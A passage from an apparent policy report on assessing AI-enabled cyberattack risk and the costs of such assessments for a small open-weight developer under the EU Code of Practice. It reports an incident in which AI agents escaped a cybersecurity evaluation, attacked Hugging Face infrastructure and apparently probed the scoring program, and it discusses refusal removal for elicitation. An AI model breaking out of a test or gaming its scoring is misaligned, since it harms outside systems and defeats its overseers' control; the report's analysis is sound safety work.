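Someone then has to judge how each term changes when attackers have a model of a given ability. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in Cybench and BountyBench by difficulty and selected five from each. They asked their nine security experts to estimate each term if attackers had a model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The ransomware scenario has ten terms, so each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of the two rounds.

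For every estimate, the expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay within that range. The researchers approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part, and the exercise takes weeks or months of their time.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. It draws a value for each term from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of yearly harm. Because all the values in a draw come from the same expert, an expert who is pessimistic about every term produces some very high totals. Most of these would disappear if each draw mixed answers from different experts.

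Simulation can give a higher average than the best guesses do. For quantities such as attempts, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the attempts per group in the invented example could lie anywhere between 5 and 20, with 8 the most likely, the mean is 9.5. The harm due to uplift is then €18.5 million instead of €14 million, although nobody has changed their best guess.

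The weakest step is estimating a stage from a benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the deception of employees, for example, yet the researchers used them for phishing scenarios too. Some experts objected that a task had little to do with the stage they had to estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview, and guessed that simply asking experts about the final outcome would work better than modelling it. In reply, someone who appeared to be one of the researchers agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation.

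Asking experts directly for a risk estimate would let them use everything they know about a model, including how it behaved in simulated networks. But if one expert answered €5 million and another €500 million, nobody could see which term they disagreed about. The developer would also have to convene the experts again for every new model, whereas it can look up a new benchmark score in the existing estimates.

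### What the nine scenarios produced

Nine experts could cover only one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

The best AI of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The term that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. Expected harm was higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

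Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall occurred because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. This lowers the mean for the same reason that a long upper range raised it in the example above.

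Both the human experts and the simulated ones estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' figures for the increase in total harm differed by more than a factor of ten in places. These differences don't show that the human experts were right, but they do mean that the ranking of the nine scenarios depends largely on one language model's opinions, so a developer should not use it to decide which scenarios to drop.

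### Finding the expensive stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look at the cost of attacks instead of total harm. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to need scarce experts or a lot of time. They compare their method to measuring inflation. Just as statisticians track the price of a fixed basket of goods, a developer can track the cost of a fixed set of typical attacks.

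Their set has seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They chose these using records of real attempts to use AI in cyber-attacks. For each type, they used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most effort. They then looked for tests of those stages and proposed measuring how much time, skill or labour a model saves.

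Cost savings enter the formula through the number of attempts. A group with a fixed budget that made five attempts a year can make eight if the cost per attempt falls by 37.5%. If writing exploits accounts for half of that cost, the model has to make it 75% cheaper to achieve this. Even making exploit writing free would only double the number of attempts. For a stage that accounts for a tenth of the cost, the number of attempts can rise by at most about 11%.

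In their own test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 unpublished challenges, including 4 of the 8 easy ones but only 1 of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale. Leading models have since become far stronger, so that conclusion is out of date, but the method of looking for bottlenecks still applies. A small developer can use it to direct its testing budget to the one or two stages where a model could make the most difference.

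### Trials with people

A human uplift study is the most direct way to measure the change in p. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants worked on three complete attack chains, and half had access to leading models of 2025.

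The differences in completed attacks were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the success rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher than without it among novices, and 5 points higher among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, but this difference was not significant either.

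A sample of this size can't rule out a considerable effect. With about 78 people in each group and success rates around 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, and it is wider for novices alone. The formula also needs more than the gain in points, because the effect on harm depends on the starting success rate. A gain of 18 points could be a rise from 2% to 20%, which multiplies the harm by ten, or from 60% to 78%, which increases it by less than a third.

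Safeguards reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI received refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three times or more. Attackers who use an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would not face these refusals, so the trial probably understates the uplift from an equally capable open model.

The larger problem is that the trial's results are dated. In a follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas participants in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

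These two studies appeared within a month of each other, and a developer that relied on the first alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about current models. The follow-up shows that an agent can do the work with little guidance. Sperisen and colleagues infer from this that anybody who can install the software could do the same, though the study did not test novices. That inference is reasonable for targets like those in the test, which had known weaknesses and nobody defending them. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target. Attackers could benefit from this too, but it is a reason to reset the target before each test.

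When the person contributes this little, an automatic test can replace the trial. Trials are still needed when people and models contribute different skills, and to find out how many people would try at all.

### What one more open-weight model adds

So far we have compared attackers who have the model with attackers who have none. But attackers can already download other models before the example company publishes its weights. The marginal risk is the harm with the new model available minus the harm with only the existing ones.

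Suppose the €24 million in the invented example is the yearly harm with the best existing open-weight model. If the company's model is weaker in every way that matters to attackers, they will ignore it and the marginal harm is zero. If it raises the success rate from 3% to 3.2%, the yearly harm rises to €25.6 million. The company can then truthfully say that its model adds €1.6 million compared with existing models, or €15.6 million compared with no model at all.

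The comparison model needs frequent updating. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, like GLM-5.2, was 4 to 7 months behind leading closed models, whereas open models had been 6 to 10 months behind for most of 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on longer attacks was more than seven months, because on the simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for cyber tasks.

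AISI cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. British and American government testers later found in a joint evaluation that the open-weight Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company that had chosen GLM-5.2 as its reference would have had to repeat the comparison.

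Risk depends on a model's price as well as its skill. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that is no more capable than existing ones but costs a seventieth as much to run could increase the number of attempted attacks. The effect would be largest for automated attacks on thousands of targets, and small for a group that spends most of its money on people.

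The case for judging models by marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents no harm if attackers have an equally good one. By the same argument, if somebody else would publish a similar model five months later, the company's release adds five months of harm, or about €670,000 at €1.6 million a year.

However, a series of models, each slightly better than the last, can all pass such a comparison. If ten releases in a row each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate rises from 3% to 5% and the yearly harm from €24 million to €40 million. Each release adds €1.6 million, so all ten would pass a limit of, say, €2 million. A rule based on single releases therefore cannot limit the total, though this does not show that any one company could have prevented the increase.

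A developer can partly address this by reporting two figures, one against the best open model available now and one against a fixed date, such as the start of 2026. The second figure keeps growing as models improve. But only a regulator that sees all the assessments could act on the total.

### Risk tiers

Developers can use risk tiers to decide how to act on such results. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two tiers for cyber risk. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model in either tier, and also during development if the model is Critical.

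The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a cyber level that a model reaches if its help cuts the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more.

In the invented example, a model at such a level would cut the cost of an attempt to a tenth, so each group could make 50 attempts a year instead of five on the same budget. Even at the original success rate of 2%, the yearly harm would be €100 million. The example model, which cuts the cost by 37.5%, is far below that level but still adds €14 million to the yearly harm. Readers therefore can't tell from a capability-based tier how much harm the developer accepts below it.

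Murray and colleagues criticise this general approach because developers that never estimate the risk cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it. They suggest regulators could eventually set limits on expected harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes using Bayesian networks, the type of linked probability model that Murray and colleagues use, to support decisions about thresholds.

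The example company could combine the two approaches. Suppose it decides not to publish if its model could add more than €20 million of harm a year. With the other terms as in the invented example, the added harm reaches that limit at a success rate of 3.75%. The company can then set its tier at the test result that its experts associate with that rate, which satisfies the Code's requirement for tiers based on measurable capability.

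The company should make two more choices before it sees any results. The first is whether the limit applies to the middle estimate or the upper end. The model passes at 3% but fails at 4%. The Code requires a safety margin, which favours using the upper end, especially for open weights, because the company cannot withdraw them later. The second choice is whether to compare the model with no model or with existing ones.

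The limit is a value judgement. The Code sets no amount in euros, and the company has a reason to set the limit high because it would gain from publishing while others bore most of the harm. Tiers also go out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends regular updates to the underlying threat models, including to reflect changes in the balance between attackers and defenders.

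### Rare disasters, better defences and divided experts

Attacks with the same average loss can carry very different risks. Suppose 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost €100,000 each and the other costs €40.1 million. The average is still €500,000, as in the example, but the chance of at least one very large loss in a year rises from 18% with 20 successful attacks to 38% with 48. A regulator concerned with systemic risk may care more about that rise than about the extra €14 million in expected losses. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extreme losses hard to estimate, and they recommend modelling them separately.

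Some disasters need their own scenario. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines how AI could help attackers build programs that spread by themselves and damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such an attack costs €20 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If a model doubles that chance, it adds €20 million to the expected harm, more than in the whole extortion example. Ten years of incident records would most likely contain no such attack, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on judgement.

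Defenders will adapt too, but Murray and colleagues leave this out of their nine models because they think attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This is plausible for the IT providers in the company's scenario, which take months to install patches, but less so for a large bank over several years. In the invented example, if better defences cut attackers' success rate with the model from 3% to 2%, the added harm would fall from €14 million to €6 million. At 1.25% it would disappear, although the formula leaves out what the defences cost. A developer can account for better defences by calculating one estimate for the first months after release and another for later years.

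Disagreement among experts is harder to correct for, because more testing of the model does not remove it. Suppose eight experts put the added harm at €14 million and a ninth puts it at €500 million. The mean is €68 million and the median is €14 million, so the choice between them could decide whether the model passes. The ninth expert may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one who has considered a worm. In the ransomware exercise, one expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, which looks like an oversight. Some experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from everyone else's, and others did not.

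The case for publishing the numbers anyway is that people can then argue about a particular term in the estimate. If the ninth expert's figure depends on the damage per attack, more hacking tests will not resolve the disagreement, but records of past losses might.

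## What an assessment costs

To produce a risk estimate, a developer has to pay for people, machines and outside testers. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, lists staff, money, information and computing among the resources that signatories must allocate to managing risk. How much of each they need depends on the following lines of the bill:

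| Line | What the developer pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running the model through the tests | More tasks and attempts, longer tasks, a more expensive model |
| Test environments | Adapting public tests, writing new tasks, building networks | New kinds of attack, and old tasks that have become too easy or too well known |
| Security specialists | Writing scenarios, getting the model to perform, reading transcripts | More scenarios and longer transcripts |
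| Isolation | Machines and controls that keep the attacks inside the test | Models that become able to break out |
| External evaluators | Fees, and staff time to support them | More thorough evaluations, and second attempts after a failed one |
| Documentation | The safety framework, the Model Report and quality management | Very little |
| Repetition | Running tests again after updates | More new versions |

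Test environments, isolation and documentation are mostly fixed costs. A developer needs an isolated network whether it tests one model or ten, and a model with twice the parameters does not need twice the documentation. The costs of computing and repeat testing vary most with the model and the number of releases.

Fixed costs weigh most on small firms because they have fewer models and less revenue to spread them over. If F is the fixed cost, v the further cost of each model and n the number of models, the average cost per model is

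F / n + v

With invented figures of €500,000 for F and €200,000 for v, a company with one model would pay €700,000, while a company with ten would pay €250,000 per model. The €700,000 is about 6% of the example company's €12 million turnover, but would be about 0.006% of a €12 billion turnover.

### Calculating the computing bill

The cost of running a set of tests is

Cost = T × A × K × P

where T is the number of tasks, A the attempts per task, K the tokens per attempt and P the price per token. With 100 tasks, 5 attempts at each, 2 million tokens per attempt and a price of $2 per million tokens, the developer pays for a billion tokens, or $2,000. Ten attempts at a cyber range with 100 million tokens each also come to a billion tokens and cost the same.

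These quantities are close to what government testers use. AISI gave models 5 to 10 attempts at each of its capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At the same price per token, 100 tasks with 10 attempts each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt would cost $5,000.

A token limit caps the cost of an assessment, but the actual cost is often much lower. At $2 per million tokens, 500 attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens each could cost $50,000. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of about $10 per attempt at that limit, and a maximum below $60. At that average, 500 attempts would cost about $5,000. Costs vary because successful attempts end early and models differ in price.

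The price per token can vary greatly between models. Li, Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 77 long computer tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). Dividing each model's cost per task by the tokens it used per task gives about $10 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.22 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. At these rates, the billion tokens in the example would cost between about $220 and $10,000.

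Long attempts are expensive partly because an agent usually sends the model the whole history of its work again at every step. If each step adds s tokens, an attempt with n steps uses about

s × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps use about 10 million tokens and 200 steps about 40 million, so doubling the length quadruples the bill. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the first hour of each three-hour run accounted for 18% of the spending and the last hour for 51%.

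Many providers charge less for input that repeats text the model has just processed. GPT-5.6 Luna, which *SecProbe* (2026) used to write security tasks, cost $0.20 per million tokens for new input, $0.02 for repeated input and $1.20 for output. If 90% of the tokens are repeated input, 8% new input and 2% output, the average price is about $0.06 per million, compared with $0.22 without the discount. Li and colleagues did not apply a discount, so their figures are probably too high for a developer that can get one.

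### What published test runs have cost

Most developers do not publish what their tests cost. According to Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, capability evaluations, including those in developers' own model reports, typically contain little or no cost analysis. The available figures, including those below, are for individual tests, not a complete cyber assessment.

The most useful cost figures for a small developer come from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026). It gave models three attempts at each of 39 Cybench tasks and stopped most models' attempts once they had cost $2.10. *SecProbe* has a budget for a larger set of cyber tasks.

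Outside cybersecurity, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) calculated the cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks from that project. *EarlyEval* (2026) collected the costs of software engineering tests.

| Source | What ran | Cost |
|---|---|---|
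| Kassianik and colleagues | One model, 39 cyber tasks, three attempts each | About $30–$95, where the model attempted most tasks |
| *SecProbe* | Nine models, 353 cyber tasks, two scaffolds | About $5,000 (budget), or $0.79 per attempt |
| Zhang and colleagues | One agent, detecting, exploiting and patching 40 flaws in BountyBench | $78–$862 |
| AISI | One attempt at a cyber task, up to 50 million tokens | About $10 on average, under $60 at most |
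| Irregular, in the same study as AISI | One attempt at a cyber task, up to 1,000 steps | From under $1 to nearly $100 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 attempts at general tasks | About $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt |
| *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* | One agent, eight general benchmarks | About $800 (median) |
| *EarlyEval* | One pass over a software engineering benchmark | Over $2,200 for the most expensive model |
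| Li and colleagues | One model, 77 long general tasks | $285–$30,581 |

A company could easily pay for most of these runs, but the figures are mainly fees for using the models. Kassianik and colleagues say their $95 excludes infrastructure and analysts' review time, so it is a small part of the cost of repeating the test from scratch.

A low bill can also mean that the test failed. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol cost Kassianik and colleagues only $1.55 because the model refused 106 of 117 attempts. An open-weight developer that tests a version of its model that refuses less often will pay more and get a more informative result.

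Weak models can be expensive to test too, because an attempt that never succeeds runs until it reaches a limit. Li and colleagues found that between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went on tasks it did not solve. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. A small developer that hopes to show its model is harmless should expect to spend most of its testing money on failed attempts.

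A small developer should also budget for mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of one scaffold because it leaked test data to the model, an error they found only after expensive test runs.

### Why tests get dearer while prices fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the leading models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

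The cost of matching an old score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because each improvement at the top takes much more computing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computing becomes ten times cheaper, but raising the score by 1% takes a hundred times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching last year's score now costs a tenth as much.

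If these trends applied to the $2,000 test, a model with the same performance would cost $200 to $400 to test a year later. A developer that kept up with the leading models would pay $6,000 to $36,000. The ranges are rough, and none of the three benchmarks concerns cybersecurity. For software engineering, the closest of the three, the estimate is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen.

Cyber tests are also becoming more expensive because models can now do longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens needed for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person takes, raised to a power of between 0.7 and 1. Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions.

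At $2 per million tokens, an attempt that uses a billion tokens costs $2,000. Five attempts at each of 100 such tasks would cost $1 million. Few developers will run that many, so most will have less evidence about the longest tasks than about the short ones.

A low token limit makes a test cheaper, but the test could then miss dangerous abilities. Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A developer whose model lags well behind the leaders may not need limits this high, but it first has to establish that its model is that far behind.

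Falling prices help attackers as well. The three criminals in the company's scenario have €25,000. If we treat a euro as a dollar and assume a price of $0.50 per million tokens, close to what AISI paid for GLM-5.2, they could buy 50 billion tokens. If the price fell to a fifth of that within a year, they could buy 250 billion. The Code requires elicitation to match what such attackers could manage, so the company may have to test more as computing gets cheaper.

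### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) describes the incident as the most prominent in a series of AI safety incidents that year. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office.

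After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

A cyber evaluation is particularly prone to this kind of accident. Testers give a skilled model hacking tools, a goal and many hours to reach it, and they often reduce its tendency to refuse. If the test network has a flaw that leads outside, the model may find it just as it finds the flaws the testers put there. A program that searches for every route to a high score may not treat the edge of the test as a limit, even if harming the outside target is not its goal.

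The incident is strong evidence that a large developer with experienced staff can fail to contain a test. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the tests that were contained. The risk is probably much lower for a model that cannot complete a simple cyber range, but the company won't know whether its model is that weak until it runs some tests.

Secure isolation adds several costs. The company needs machines with no connection to its office network or the internet, and separate accounts that hold no real passwords or customer data. It has to copy in all the software that the tasks would normally download. Someone who did not build the network should check it before the first run.

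The company also has to watch the tests and be able to stop them. If each run lasts 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, watching ten in a row would take 154 hours, or about a month of one person's working time. Running them at the same time would save hours but give that person more to follow.

An open-weight developer can run both its own model and an open-weight comparison model inside the isolated network, whereas a tester who rents a model from another company must keep a connection to that company open. This advantage is smaller if the model is too large for the machines the developer can set aside.

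An escape would be expensive for a small company even if it did little damage. The company would have to stop testing, find out what happened, deal with the owner of the affected system and, after a serious breach, report to the AI Office. It would have perhaps two security specialists, and both might have to drop all their other work.

### A budget for the example company

The budget below covers the company's cyber assessment and one year of updates. It treats one dollar as equal to one euro. Some of the prices are old because the available pay and fee figures come from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance.

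The Future Society used San Francisco salaries of €424,906 a year for a specialist in testing AI models and €200,000 for operations or legal staff. It put San Francisco pay at two to three times the EU level. On that basis, a specialist in the EU costs about €11,800 to €17,700 a month, and an operations or legal employee about €5,600 to €8,300. The low and high cases use the bottom and top of these ranges. The figures exclude employers' social contributions, and pay for these skills has probably risen since 2023.

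For external evaluators, The Future Society assumed a rate of $3,000 a day, ten expert-days for each month of evaluation and about €30,000 for support costs. It based these assumptions partly on interviews and on fees in other industries, such as medical devices, because there was no mature market for AI evaluations.

| Line | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | €4,000 | €106,000 |
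| Test environments | €12,000 | €124,000 |
| Security specialists | €47,000 | €212,000 |
| Isolation | €17,000 | €93,000 |
| External evaluators | €60,000 | €240,000 |
| Documentation | €17,000 | €360,000 |
| Repetition | €17,000 | €227,000 |
| **Total** | **€174,000** | **€1,362,000** |

The entries rest on these assumptions:

- **Computing.** In the low case, the company's model and the comparison model each make five attempts at 100 tasks with 2 million tokens, and ten attempts at a range with 100 million. That is 4 billion tokens at $0.50 per million. In the high case, each model makes five attempts at 200 tasks with 10 million tokens and 30 range attempts, all with two scaffolds. That is 52 billion tokens at $2 per million. Both cases include about $1,800 to train a version that refuses less often.
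- **Test environments.** Kapoor and colleagues write that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. Four public tests therefore take about a month. In the high case, the company also writes 50 tasks based on recent flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that adding a system or task to BountyBench took up to tens of hours. At 20 hours each, 50 tasks take about six months.
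- **Security specialists.** The work of writing scenarios, running tests, reading transcripts and estimating the risk takes four person-months in the low case and twelve in the high case.
- **Isolation.** This is one person-month and €5,000 of equipment in the low case, and three person-months and €40,000 in the high case. These are guesses, since the costs depend on what the company already owns.
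- **External evaluators.** The low case has a one-month evaluation. The high case has a three-month evaluation that the model fails, followed by a second of the same length.
- **Documentation.** The low case has three months of an operations or legal employee's time. The high case uses The Future Society's flat €360,000, most of which is for a quality management system.
- **Repetition.** The company releases one new version in the low case and two in the high case, and repeats part of the work each time.

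In the low case, the assessment costs about 1.5% of the company's turnover, or about 0.6% of the $28 million cost of training the model. In the high case, it costs about 11% of turnover, or about 5% of the training cost. The high cost could turn a year's profit into a loss, but neither cost would determine whether the company could afford to train such a model.

Most of the money pays for people. Even with the repeated runs, computing is only 3% of the total in the low case and 15% in the high case, so cheaper tokens would not reduce the total much. In the high case, 42% goes to test environments, isolation and documentation, which are mostly fixed costs. If the company could spread those three costs over ten models, the average cost per model would fall by 38%.

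The staff figures assume that the company can hire specialists for only as long as it needs them. It could easily have to use outside experts instead, because few specialists will give up a permanent job for four months' work. At $3,000 a day, outside experts would raise the cost of the four months in the low case from €47,000 to €240,000 and more than double the total.

The low case also tests the model less thoroughly than the company's scenario requires. It uses 2 billion tokens on the company's own model, while the three criminals could buy 50 billion if they spent their whole budget on computing. The high case uses 26 billion. A critic could reasonably say that the low case is cheap because it leaves out some of the elicitation the Code asks for. The low case might still be enough if the model clearly fails at tasks far easier than the attack in the scenario.

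Both cases leave out some costs. A panel of nine experts like the one Murray and colleagues convened would add €81,000 if each expert worked three days at the same daily rate. The Code's other three systemic risks need their own tests, although the four assessments can share much of the documentation. Automatic task writing could reduce the bill. *SecProbe* puts the model fees for generating one task at about $0.64, or $32 for 50 tasks. But somebody would still have to check that the tasks measure what the company needs to know.

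### The dispute over the burden

In December 2023, while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, The Future Society estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It called these costs negligible and recommended stricter binding rules than those under negotiation.

The calculation covered a version of the rules proposed by the European Parliament, which The Future Society considered the heaviest under discussion, not the Act as adopted. It added up three items. Internal evaluations took five extra staff three months for the smallest models and longer for larger ones. External evaluations cost between about €101,000 and €410,000, and documentation and quality management cost a flat €360,000.

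For a model the size of GPT-4, these items cost about €1.03 million, or 0.22% of an estimated investment of €457 million. The example company's model used almost the same amount of training compute, but €1.03 million is nearly 4% of the company's training cost and almost 9% of its turnover.

The percentages differ because The Future Society's investment figure included the purchase of about 25,000 chips, other hardware and a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff. It argued that the leading developers often bought their own chips and were limited by capital. That was a sensible description of those developers in 2023, but it does not fit a company that rents chips for a single training run.

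The cost estimate could be too high or too low. It uses San Francisco salaries, which makes it too high for most European companies. But it has no separate item for isolated test networks or for repeating the assessment after updates, and it assumes that the company already has a team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour.

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, similarly assumed that a big company was already taking reasonable steps to assess and reduce major risks. He estimated that such a company would need at most one additional programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to comply with the rules on systemic risk. He said it might need more, but certainly not several dozen.

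His one exception was a proposed target for the engineering time spent getting models to show their full ability in tests. For the highest risk tiers, the draft set this at 75% of the time spent on the company's largest project outside safety. Brundage objected that such a project might employ hundreds of people, so a company would have to hire nearly twice as many engineers or cut back its other work. The final Code has only a general provision for a qualified team and an adequate computing budget.

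Three extra employees would hardly be noticed in a company of 3,000, but they would be 5% of the example company's workforce. That company would probably need more than three, since it has no established safety team for them to join. Brundage thinks compliance is mostly feasible for large firms, but we can infer little from that about small ones, and he did not claim we could. He suggested that outside assessors could spend a week inside a small company every few months and take over much of the paperwork.

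ACT | The App Association, a trade group for small technology companies, argued that the third draft of the Code promised flexibility but in effect held small firms to the same standards as major developers. Evaluations had to meet a standard comparable to that of leading scientific journals or machine learning conferences. A small company that could not do this had to notify the AI Office and negotiate an alternative, but the draft gave no examples of what the Office would accept.

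The complaint gives no cost figures, so it cannot show that the burden is excessive. Its point about uncertainty is stronger. The budget's low and high cases differ by almost €1.2 million, largely because of choices about how much testing and documentation is enough. A company that does not know what the AI Office will accept may pay for the high case to be safe, or delay its release while it asks.

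These positions can be reconciled. The assessment can be a negligible expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on each model and already tests them, but a serious one for a company that has to build its first isolated network and hire its first security specialist. Regulators would need actual bills from small developers to find out how serious.

Lower standards for small firms would reduce their burden, but Brundage objected to them on safety grounds. Under the second draft, a company that published a model's weights did not need staff to test it for misuse, while a company that offered the same model through its own servers had to test it before release. He thought this was backwards, because a company can still change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers.

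## Spending less on tests without missing a dangerous model

A small developer can save money without lowering its standards by running expensive tests only where cheap ones leave doubt. How much testing the AI Office may demand depends on proportionality, a principle of EU law that limits the burdens authorities can impose. After workshops organised by the AI Office, Mougan and colleagues published a framework in *Science* in February 2026 for applying this principle to tests of AI models. Several of them work at the Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, so the framework does not bind the Office.

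### Three legal questions

Under the principle, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. A test is suitable if it provides at least a minimum of information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria for judging this:

- **Realistic.** The test reflects the conditions that attackers face in practice.
- **Sensitive.** The score changes when the model's ability changes. A test that every model passes, or that none does, fails this criterion.
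- **Specific.** The test measures something that matters for the harm scenario, such as one stage of the attack.
- **Rigorous.** The test is valid and reliable, and follows technical standards.

A test can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Ten runs on a replica of an IT provider's network would be realistic for the example company's scenario but would leave a wide margin of error. A thousand short tasks would be more rigorous but less realistic. The framework sets no minimum for any criterion, so whether a test is good enough has to be judged case by case.

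A test is necessary if no other test is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden consists of the money, computing and staff time needed to develop and run the test, and its intrusiveness. A test is intrusive to the extent that it interferes with the provider's business, infrastructure or users, for instance because testers need access to sensitive parts of the model. For the example company, intrusiveness matters mostly before release, since anyone can test published weights without the company's help.

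A test is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh the information it provides. This depends on how risky the model appears and on the provider's size, so an €80,000 test could be reasonable for a large company and excessive for a small one with a weak model. But open release can itself be an early sign of higher risk. A constraint also counts for less if the provider caused it. For example, a company that has promised customers a release in three weeks would have little reason to object that a test takes four weeks.

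Mougan and colleagues also give considerable weight to the precautionary principle, under which testing continues until the evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate. A small company therefore probably can't stop testing just because its budget has run out. It could challenge a demand for more tests in court, but EU courts leave regulators some discretion in complex technical matters.

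### Burden against effectiveness

Mougan and colleagues picture the choice of test as a graph with burden on one axis and effectiveness on the other. Each test method forms a curve, because testers can run the same method with more tasks or a better scaffold. A test is on the frontier if no other test is as effective for a lower burden.

Suppose one test costs €5,000 and detects 95% of dangerous models, a second costs €20,000 and detects 90%, and a third costs €80,000 and detects all of them. The second test can be ruled out because the first costs less and detects more. The choice between the first and third depends on whether detecting the last 5% is worth another €75,000.

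Real tests are harder to rank because they provide different kinds of information. If the €20,000 test were the only one that covered web applications, a developer might still need it. Mougan and colleagues conclude that no single measure of effectiveness is enough and that someone has to judge which differences matter.

### The case study of three cyber tests

Their example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests:

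| Test | What it offers | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | A cheap screen. Failure is informative because the model gets so much help, but success is only a weak sign of risk | Low set-up and running costs |
| BountyBench | Conditions closer to experts' work, and more kinds of task, so testers can see where a model fails | Several systems to set up and connect, and more computing |
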